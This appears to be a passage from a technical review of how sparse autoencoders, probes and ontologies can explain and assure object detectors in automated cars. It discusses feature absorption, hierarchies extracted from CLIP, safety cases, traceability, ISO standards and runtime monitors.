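The third requirement corresponds to the axiom Shows_Tennis_Racket ⊑ Shows_Tennis. SAEs often violate this axiom through feature absorption. For example, on a photograph of a tennis racket, the "tennis racket" feature is active but the "tennis" feature is not, although "tennis" is active on other photographs of the sport.

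A simplified calculation shows why the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose the network represents tennis by a direction t and rackets by a direction r, which are perpendicular and have length 1. A photograph of a tennis racket has the activations t + r. If the SAE's directions must also have length 1, it can reconstruct these activations perfectly in two ways:

| Solution | Active features | Total activation |
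|---|---|---|
| Separate | "tennis" with direction t, at 1; "tennis racket" with direction r, at 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | "tennis racket" with direction (t + r)/√2, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so training favours the absorbed one, which has the lower penalty. With TopK, the absorbed solution also frees a place for another feature. The encoder can keep "tennis" inactive just by subtracting the racket direction when it calculates that feature. The feature then represents tennis with no racket in sight. Anyone who names it from its top images will miss this, because those images all still show tennis.

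This can leave an A-Box incomplete or contradictory. A mapping step might write an assertion for every active feature of a detector, and a person with an umbrella might activate "pedestrian with umbrella" but not "pedestrian". Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner can still derive the missing statement if the T-Box contains Pedestrian_with_Umbrella ⊑ Pedestrian, but someone must have identified the umbrella feature and written that axiom. If the mapping step treats an inactive feature as false, the A-Box contradicts the axiom, and a monitor that checks only "pedestrian" will miss the person.

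Grandien and colleagues also describe soft absorption, in which both features are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. If the parent is asserted only when its activation exceeds a threshold, soft absorption could leave that assertion out.

### How good are the learned hierarchies?

Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. Most kinds do not produce an explicit hierarchy, so they built one from the features' activations. They linked a child feature to a parent if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, with cases weighted by the child's strength. They then removed small and noisy groups. The table gives the averages for four kinds trained on CLIP.

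| Kind of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 of 6,144 | 80 | Parents are rarely active together with a child |
| Trained with nested sets of features | 1,012 of 6,144 | 2 | Mostly abstract features |
| Trained with nested sparsity levels | 3,341 of 6,144 | 1,147 | About 1,700 features may be near-duplicates |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 of 6,137 | 0 | Children are rarely more specific than their parents |

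The 90% rule makes these hierarchies look better than they are, because it excludes pairs with severe absorption. Even among the pairs that passed, every kind of SAE had many groups in which the parent's activation fell as the children's rose. Similar features also tended only weakly to be close together in the hierarchy. The correlation was 0.25 for the SAE with nested sparsity levels and lower for the others.

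*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-SAE, a sparse autoencoder in which a child feature such as "corgi" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is. In the language model it was developed on, one feature for marriage had children for divorce and engagement. On images, the design still ensured that every active child had an active parent, but many children had no recognisable meaning. Grandien and colleagues measured a feature's specificity by the similarity of the images that activate it. By this measure, children are more specific than their parents in 94% of the links in WordNet's hierarchy of ImageNet classes, but in almost none of H-SAE's links.

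H-SAE also allows only one active child feature per parent feature. That may suit a single word better than a street scene with both a child and an adult under "pedestrian".

Some of the learned groups make sense. The SAE with nested sparsity levels put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, though it also put angels under birds. Another parent, "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP learned from captions, and these things share a word. In a driving system, a feature for "crossing" could combine pedestrian crossings and railway crossings in the same way, although a car has to behave differently at each.

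### A class hierarchy extracted from CLIP

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extracted a hierarchy from CLIP without an SAE. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so a vector for a class can be obtained from the class's name alone. They used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

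1. They gave CLIP the text "a photo of a cat", and the same for the other classes, and recorded the vectors.
2. They merged the most similar vectors step by step into larger groups and represented each group by the average of its members.
3. They collected possible names for each group from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph of everyday facts, and chose the name whose own vector was closest to the average.

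The researchers tested the hierarchy by classifying pictures from the top down, following the closest branch at each step. With a large version of CLIP, this classified 92% of pictures correctly, compared with 95% when each picture was compared directly with the ten class vectors. With a smaller version and bare class names, it classified only 46% correctly. That hierarchy first separated vehicles from everything else, then meat from non-meat. ConceptNet supplied names through relations such as "made of" and "has property" as well as "is a", so a parent is not always a more general class. The method also returns a tree for any set of vectors, whether or not the network uses a hierarchy.

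Keser and colleagues then compared CLIP with outside hierarchies. They took a tree from earlier work, named its groups with WordNet or GPT-4, and added the names of each class's parent groups to its text, as in "animal, pet, cat". The accuracy of the large version of CLIP fell from 95% to 52% with WordNet's names and to 54% with GPT-4's. CLIP misclassified most pictures of the classes whose parent names included technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate".

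The researchers conclude that CLIP's knowledge either conflicts with these parts of the ontologies or lacks them. Wording may explain part of the drop, since captions rarely contain such terms. A good control would add the parents from CLIP's own hierarchy in the same format. The paper reports that doing so changed nothing, but its figures are identical to those for following the branches, so it is unclear whether they come from the control.

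The paper proposes, but does not test, a way to handle unfamiliar objects. If a picture is close to "animal" but not to any of the classes below it, the system could report an unknown animal. Similarly, a mapping step could assert Traffic_Participant for the motorised tricycle.

### Are single neurons clear enough?

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the assumption that single neurons are too mixed to study directly. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisited InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions stood for coarser concepts, such as cars in general, rather than mixing unrelated things. Larger versions had separate neurons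 for different kinds of car.

Cammarata also examined language models and found that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. The figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The other studies cover only language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" for both. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Making the model get a fact wrong still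 usually required changing many neurons.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

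A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

If these results hold for object detectors, an investigator could examine the detector's own neurons and avoid the SAE's reconstruction error. So far, the only vision evidence among them comes from models that classify whole photographs. Weak activations could also be a problem, as with the crosswalk neuron that was active on more than a quarter of other pictures. A neuron can also detect one clear feature, such as the left edge of a wheel arch, that has no counterpart in a traffic ontology.

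### Three methods compared

| | Ontology over outputs | Probe | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | How a conclusion follows from the reported objects | Whether a layer contains information about a concept | Which learned features are active in a layer |
| Labels needed | None beyond the detector's training labels, but experts must write axioms | Images with and without each concept | None for training, but someone must name the features |
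| Who chooses the vocabulary | Domain experts, in advance | The researcher, one concept at a time | Training determines the features, and people or programs name them |
| Support for logical inference | Yes, within the axioms | Only if an ontology relates the concepts | Only with an ontology, and absorption can break its subclass rules |
| Evidence of causal use | Shows what the reasoner used, nothing about the detector | Requires changing the activations | Requires the same, though each feature has a direction that researchers can remove |
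| Typical failure | A missing or false assertion | Detecting something that merely accompanies the concept | Absorption, misleading names and lost information |

### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The car's detector reports only the van, and the car keeps its speed until the detector finds her half a second later. An investigator has the recording and can rerun the detector on it.

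The trace shows which rule kept the speed constant and that the rule had no assertion about a person available to it. It can't show why the detector missed the pedestrian. The investigator can add Pedestrian(o3) and the pedestrian's position by hand, then rerun the reasoner and planner. If the car still doesn't slow down, the missed detection was not the only fault.

Next, the investigator could apply a probe for legs to several layers. If it finds legs at her position in a middle layer but not in a later one, the detector may have lost the information in between. If it finds none in any layer, the detector may never have encoded her legs, or the probe may be too weak. Testing the probe on similar pedestrians that the detector found would help distinguish these last two explanations.

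An SAE could suggest a cause that nobody had considered. The investigator would compare the features active at her position in the frame where the detector missed her with those active half a second later. If one feature is active only in the earlier frame, and the images that activate it most strongly show people on advertising posters, the detector may have treated her as part of a picture on the van.

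To test this, the investigator would first check that replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the person score at its original 0.22. Removing the poster feature and running the remaining layers might then raise the score to 0.61, above a reporting threshold of 0.5. If removing other features of similar strength changed the score little, the poster feature would be a plausible cause of the miss.

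The result could still depend on the size of the change. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. The investigator should therefore test partial reductions of the poster feature as well as its full removal, and repeat the test on other pedestrians the network missed.

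Because of absorption, it is risky to infer from an inactive "pedestrian" feature that the detector did not represent the pedestrian in the missed frame. It may have represented her through a more specific feature, such as "person beside a vehicle".

The SAE must also capture enough spatial detail. The SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 described a whole image with at most 64 active features, which might not include one for a small, half-hidden figure. Grandien and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-4 worked on 280 patches per image, which is closer to what an investigator needs. But CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 are all general-purpose models, and explaining this miss would require an SAE trained on the car's own detector.

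### Naming and testing features with an ontology

Engineers could combine the methods by linking features to ontology classes. Suppose labelled images show that features 17, 203 and 911 are each active almost only for pedestrians. An axiom could then state

F17 ⊔ F203 ⊔ F911 ⊑ Pedestrian.

Any one of the three features is enough to infer a pedestrian, so it matters less if absorption stops another from activating. The axiom gives only a sufficient condition, so it can never establish that no pedestrian is present.

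As with the crosswalk neuron, even a low rate of false activations could produce many false assertions, because most image patches show no pedestrian.

Engineers can also use the ontology to test the features. If the T-Box defines pedestrians and vehicles as disjoint, they can search for patches where the features for both are strongly active. Some of these patches will simply show a person in front of a car. Others may reveal a misnamed feature or, as with "pool", one that combines things the ontology separates.

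Olson and colleagues used WordNet to identify features that match general concepts, and Keser and colleagues used ConceptNet to name groups of classes. Concept induction uses a class hierarchy to label single neurons. None of these studies wrote the results into an A-Box and measured whether a reasoner detected more of the pedestrians the network had missed. The closest work is Schwalbe and colleagues' monitor, which uses probes for body parts.

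Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing the top of the hierarchy in advance and having the SAE learn the rest. A traffic ontology could supply "road user" and "pedestrian", and the SAE would learn the kinds of pedestrian that the detector distinguishes. They have not yet built such a system.

Discovered features would have to compete with ordinary probes, which may be the better choice for concepts that already have labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared ways of detecting harmful text in language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons they selected without labelled examples usually did less well than classifiers trained on such examples. There are plenty of labelled images of pedestrians, so for this concept discovered features may be more useful for suggesting what to test than for triggering warnings.

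## What can a trace contribute to a safety case?

Establishing that a car is safe enough to drive among pedestrians requires a safety case, also called an assurance case. *An Ontology for Safety Assurance Information Management*, by Almendra, Silva and Campelo, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Finding out why a detector missed one pedestrian is not enough to make that argument.

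A safety case for an automated car might claim that the car gives way to pedestrians on city streets in daylight. To support this, the developers could argue that the detector misses few pedestrians, that the rules recognise situations where someone may step out, and that the car brakes in time. They have to measure the miss rate on many images and the braking distance on a track. A trace helps mostly with the argument about the rules, because an engineer can read the axioms and check how the reasoner applied them.

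### Two kinds of traceability

For ordinary software, safety engineers use "traceability" to mean a link between a requirement and the code that implements it. A programmer might record this link by writing "REQ_123" above a function. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that such links help engineers find functions with no requirement, which may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted, and requirements with no function, which the programmers may have forgotten. A reasoner's trace instead links a single conclusion, such as "an occluded pedestrian has access to the road", to the inputs behind it at one moment.

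Most requirements are too general to link directly to code, so engineers refine them first. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, calls for low-level requirements from which a programmer can write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally cannot produce these for a function that needs a neural network. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" down into requirements that detailed, they could program the function directly. They train a network instead because decades of hand-made decompositions performed worse in computer vision.

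Aravantinos and Diehl propose two substitutes. One is a "domain coverage model", which divides a requirement such as "recognise obstacles in an urban context" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers then link each training image to a part. The other is a record of trial and error, in which engineers link each version of the network to the previous one and show that its score improved. A developer could cheat by hiding the failed attempts and presenting the final version as the first.

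SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that linking requirements to training images gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. This is a serious limitation. If a training set contains ten thousand pictures of roundabouts, the engineers evidently considered roundabouts, but they can only find out how well the network handles them by testing it.

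An ontology restores ordinary traceability for part of the system, because people write the axioms, rules and mapping code and can link them to requirements. Suppose they link the requirement "slow down for people who may enter the road" to the axiom that defines VRU_with_Road_Access. They can then trace any justification that contains this axiom back to the requirement as well as to the detections. The detector still has only test results to support it.

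Almendra and colleagues apply an ontology to the project documents rather than to street scenes. It contains concepts such as hazard, cause and safety requirement, and rules such as "if A mitigates B and B causes C, then A mitigates C". Database queries then search for gaps, such as hazards that no safety requirement mitigates. A reasoner alone would not report these gaps, because the open-world assumption treats a missing link as unknown rather than false.

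They tried it on the published documents of a pump that gives patients painkillers on demand. From 94 items and 203 links, the reasoner inferred another 105 links, and seven of the twelve gap queries found possible problems. The paper does not report how many of these possible problems mattered for safety.

### One meaning for "pedestrian"

An ontology may help a safety case most by providing shared definitions, which doesn't require running a reasoner in the car. Westhofen and colleagues point out that people can use one word for different things and different words for the same thing. An agreed ontology reduces these mismatches between the teams that label images, run tests and write the safety argument.

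Suppose the labellers of the test images do not count people on electric scooters as pedestrians, and the detector misses 2% of the pedestrians they labelled. The safety argument combines this figure with a street survey of how many pedestrians a car meets. The survey did include scooter riders, who made up 10% of the total. If the detector misses 20% of scooter riders, the miss rate for the people in the survey is

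0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%,

almost twice the figure in the safety case. Since nobody tested the detector on scooter riders, it might miss none of them or all of them. The evidence therefore shows only that the overall rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%.

The mismatch could also make the detector worse. When the detector reports a scooter rider as a pedestrian, the test counts this as a false alarm, so engineers trying to reduce false alarms may train it to ignore scooter riders.

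A shared definition helps only if the labellers follow it, and an omission in it can spread to everyone who uses it. If an electric scooter counts as a vehicle, its rider is neither a pedestrian nor a bicyclist in A.U.T.O., and so is not a vulnerable road user. The labels, tests and safety argument would then be consistent, but all of them would leave out scooter riders.

The argument for shared definitions is based on examples like this one. Westhofen and colleagues tested their ontology on traffic recordings but did not measure whether teams that share an ontology make fewer such mistakes.

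### Operating conditions and test coverage

A safety case applies only under the conditions engineers designed the system for, known as its operational design domain. The boundaries of this domain are not always obvious. Aravantinos and Diehl, for example, ask whether a stretch of motorway within city limits counts as urban. An ontology can record a single answer for everyone to use.

A reasoner could also check whether the car is still within these conditions. Suppose the design excludes heavy rain. An assertion of heavy rain shows that the car is outside its domain, but under the open-world assumption, the absence of that assertion does not show that the car is inside it. The system needs an explicit "no heavy rain" from a sensor, and a cautious design would treat "unknown" as heavy rain.

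In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, Herrmann, Witt and colleagues propose an ontology of the environments in which a perception network has to work. They demonstrate it by creating a synthetic test dataset for a scenario similar to those of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. The demonstration supports using an ontology to design test data, which is a different task from recognising on the road that a car has left its domain.

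Engineers can measure test coverage with the same vocabulary. With four types of road user, three degrees of occlusion, three kinds of weather and two light levels, there are 72 combinations. If the tests include 60 of them, coverage is 83%, and the engineers can list the missing 12. But if someone adds scooter riders as a fifth type, there are 90 combinations and coverage drops to 67%, although the tests are the same. A high figure may therefore only mean that the vocabulary has few categories.

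Testing a combination once also proves little. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians, engineers need about 300 independent tests without a miss. Showing this for each of the 90 combinations takes about 27,000 tests.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, prefer to measure test coverage by counting scene combinations rather than activated neurons. They cite research in which activating more neurons did not necessarily reveal more faults. This is a good reason to distrust neuron counts, but the paper reports no experiment in which using scene combinations instead revealed more faults.

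### After an incident

Westhofen and colleagues suggest that investigators could retrace an inference after an incident, but this is also untested. To do it correctly, investigators would need the exact version of everything that produced the inference. Suppose a pedestrian stood 4.2 metres from the lane when the limit for "near" was 4 metres, and engineers later raised the limit to 5 metres. An investigator who reran the recording with the new ontology would derive that she had access to the road, and might wrongly conclude that the car's system had derived this at the time and failed to act on it.

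The log therefore has to identify the versions of the T-Box, mapping code, map and network weights. This takes discipline. Aravantinos and Diehl note that developers easily lose track of which dataset version they used to train a network. Investigators also need the sensor recording, because when the network misses a pedestrian, the log contains no assertion about that pedestrian to trace.

### What do standards and the law require?

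Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, cover different causes of danger in road vehicles.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed camera chip. Part 8 of the standard covers the traceability of safety requirements, configuration management and confidence in software tools (ISO, 2018). Developers who rely on a reasoner to check their safety evidence would therefore have to justify relying on it.

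ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as built but don't perform well enough, such as a detector that misses a person in a carnival costume. It provides a general framework for the safety argument and guidance on design, testing and operation.

**ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both to AI. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for one set of detailed requirements, so the document sets out principles for a safety argument specific to each project. It covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the function itself, which makes it relevant to a second network that checks the first.

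The published scopes of these documents do not call for an ontology, and no heading in the table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions one. An ontology is one possible way to produce some of the evidence.

The EU AI Act also does not prescribe a method. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret their output. A trace could help meet both requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 leaves cars to the separate laws on vehicle approval.

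### Assurance proposals from 2026

Zheng and colleagues propose building the safety argument around the boundaries between components. Each component gets a contract listing the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. Engineers then check that each component's guarantees satisfy the next component's assumptions.

Suppose a planner is safe only if it receives information about a pedestrian within 0.5 seconds after the pedestrian becomes visible. The detector's contract allows 0.4 seconds, and the contract for mapping and reasoning allows another 0.15. Both components can meet their contracts and still take 0.55 seconds together, which is too long.

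The mapping step needs particular care because its output can be correctly formatted but misrepresent the scene. If the code swaps two names, it may assert that the pedestrian is blocking the view of the van. The assertion passes a format check, but the reasoner no longer finds an occluded pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify that the mapping preserves relations, positions and uncertainty. They treat the resulting symbolic description as a point for making checks, and warn against assuming that it describes the street accurately.

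While the car is driving, a monitor would check whether the contracts still hold. If not, a simpler controller with verified safety properties would take over and, for instance, slow the car down. This would limit the damage that an unverified network can do, provided the monitor detects the problem. A monitor that relies on the A-Box alone would not react to a pedestrian whom the detector confidently missed. The proposal is a research agenda, and its supporting examples come from separate systems, not from a test of the complete design.

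*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places systems on a scale of assurance, from networks trained without formal requirements, which need outside validation, to networks whose design guarantees that they meet a requirement. In between, developers can penalise violations during training or add a final layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero.

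Such a layer could guarantee that a network never labels one object as both a pedestrian and a post, but the label could still be wrong. Chiatti and colleagues say a central open problem is how to balance assurances against their limits and scale them up to complex systems.

### Do traces help people find faults?

There is little evidence on this question. Almendra and colleagues surveyed seven professionals, five of whom had more than ten years' experience with safety-critical systems. The participants watched short videos about the ontology and browsed the answers it had produced for two projects. Five of the seven considered the gap queries relevant "to a great extent", and the other two "somewhat".

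They were less convinced that the ontology would reduce the work of reviewing safety links. One answered "to a great extent", five "somewhat" and one "not at all". The "not at all" came from one of the three participants who had worked on more than ten projects with assurance cases. Another comment was that unless the tool is qualified, "the reviewer cannot rely on the information provided". The survey measured opinions, and no participant had to find a planted fault.

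In *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, Maddalena, Baião and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on ontologies and explainable AI from 2018 to 2025, many of them biomedical. They found that 17 addressed whether ontologies make explanations richer or easier to understand, but that most studies lacked a systematic evaluation with users.

Researchers often measured the model rather than its users. In one study, they grouped a model's inputs by known sets of genes, masked these groups and measured how well the model still predicted. Maddalena and colleagues take the result as a sign of greater user trust, but prediction accuracy does not measure what users trust or understand. For another model, they mention preliminary feedback from users. They searched only one database and excluded conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their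 work, so they may have missed relevant user studies.

Without such studies, a readable trace may increase people's confidence more than it increases safety. Maddalena and colleagues warn that superficial explanations can reinforce cognitive biases. Suppose a reasoner draws 100 conclusions about a street, and five are false because of detection errors. A reviewer who reads all 100 derivations will find no mistake in the logic, and may become more confident in all the conclusions, including the five false ones.

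An experiment could measure this effect by having two groups of engineers review the same recordings, which would contain wrong axioms, false detections and missed pedestrians. Both groups would have the video and the detector's output, but only one would have the traces. The researchers would count the faults of each kind that each group found and ask the engineers how confident they were that none remained. The traces might help the engineers find wrong axioms and false detections but draw their attention away from the video, so that they overlook more missed pedestrians.
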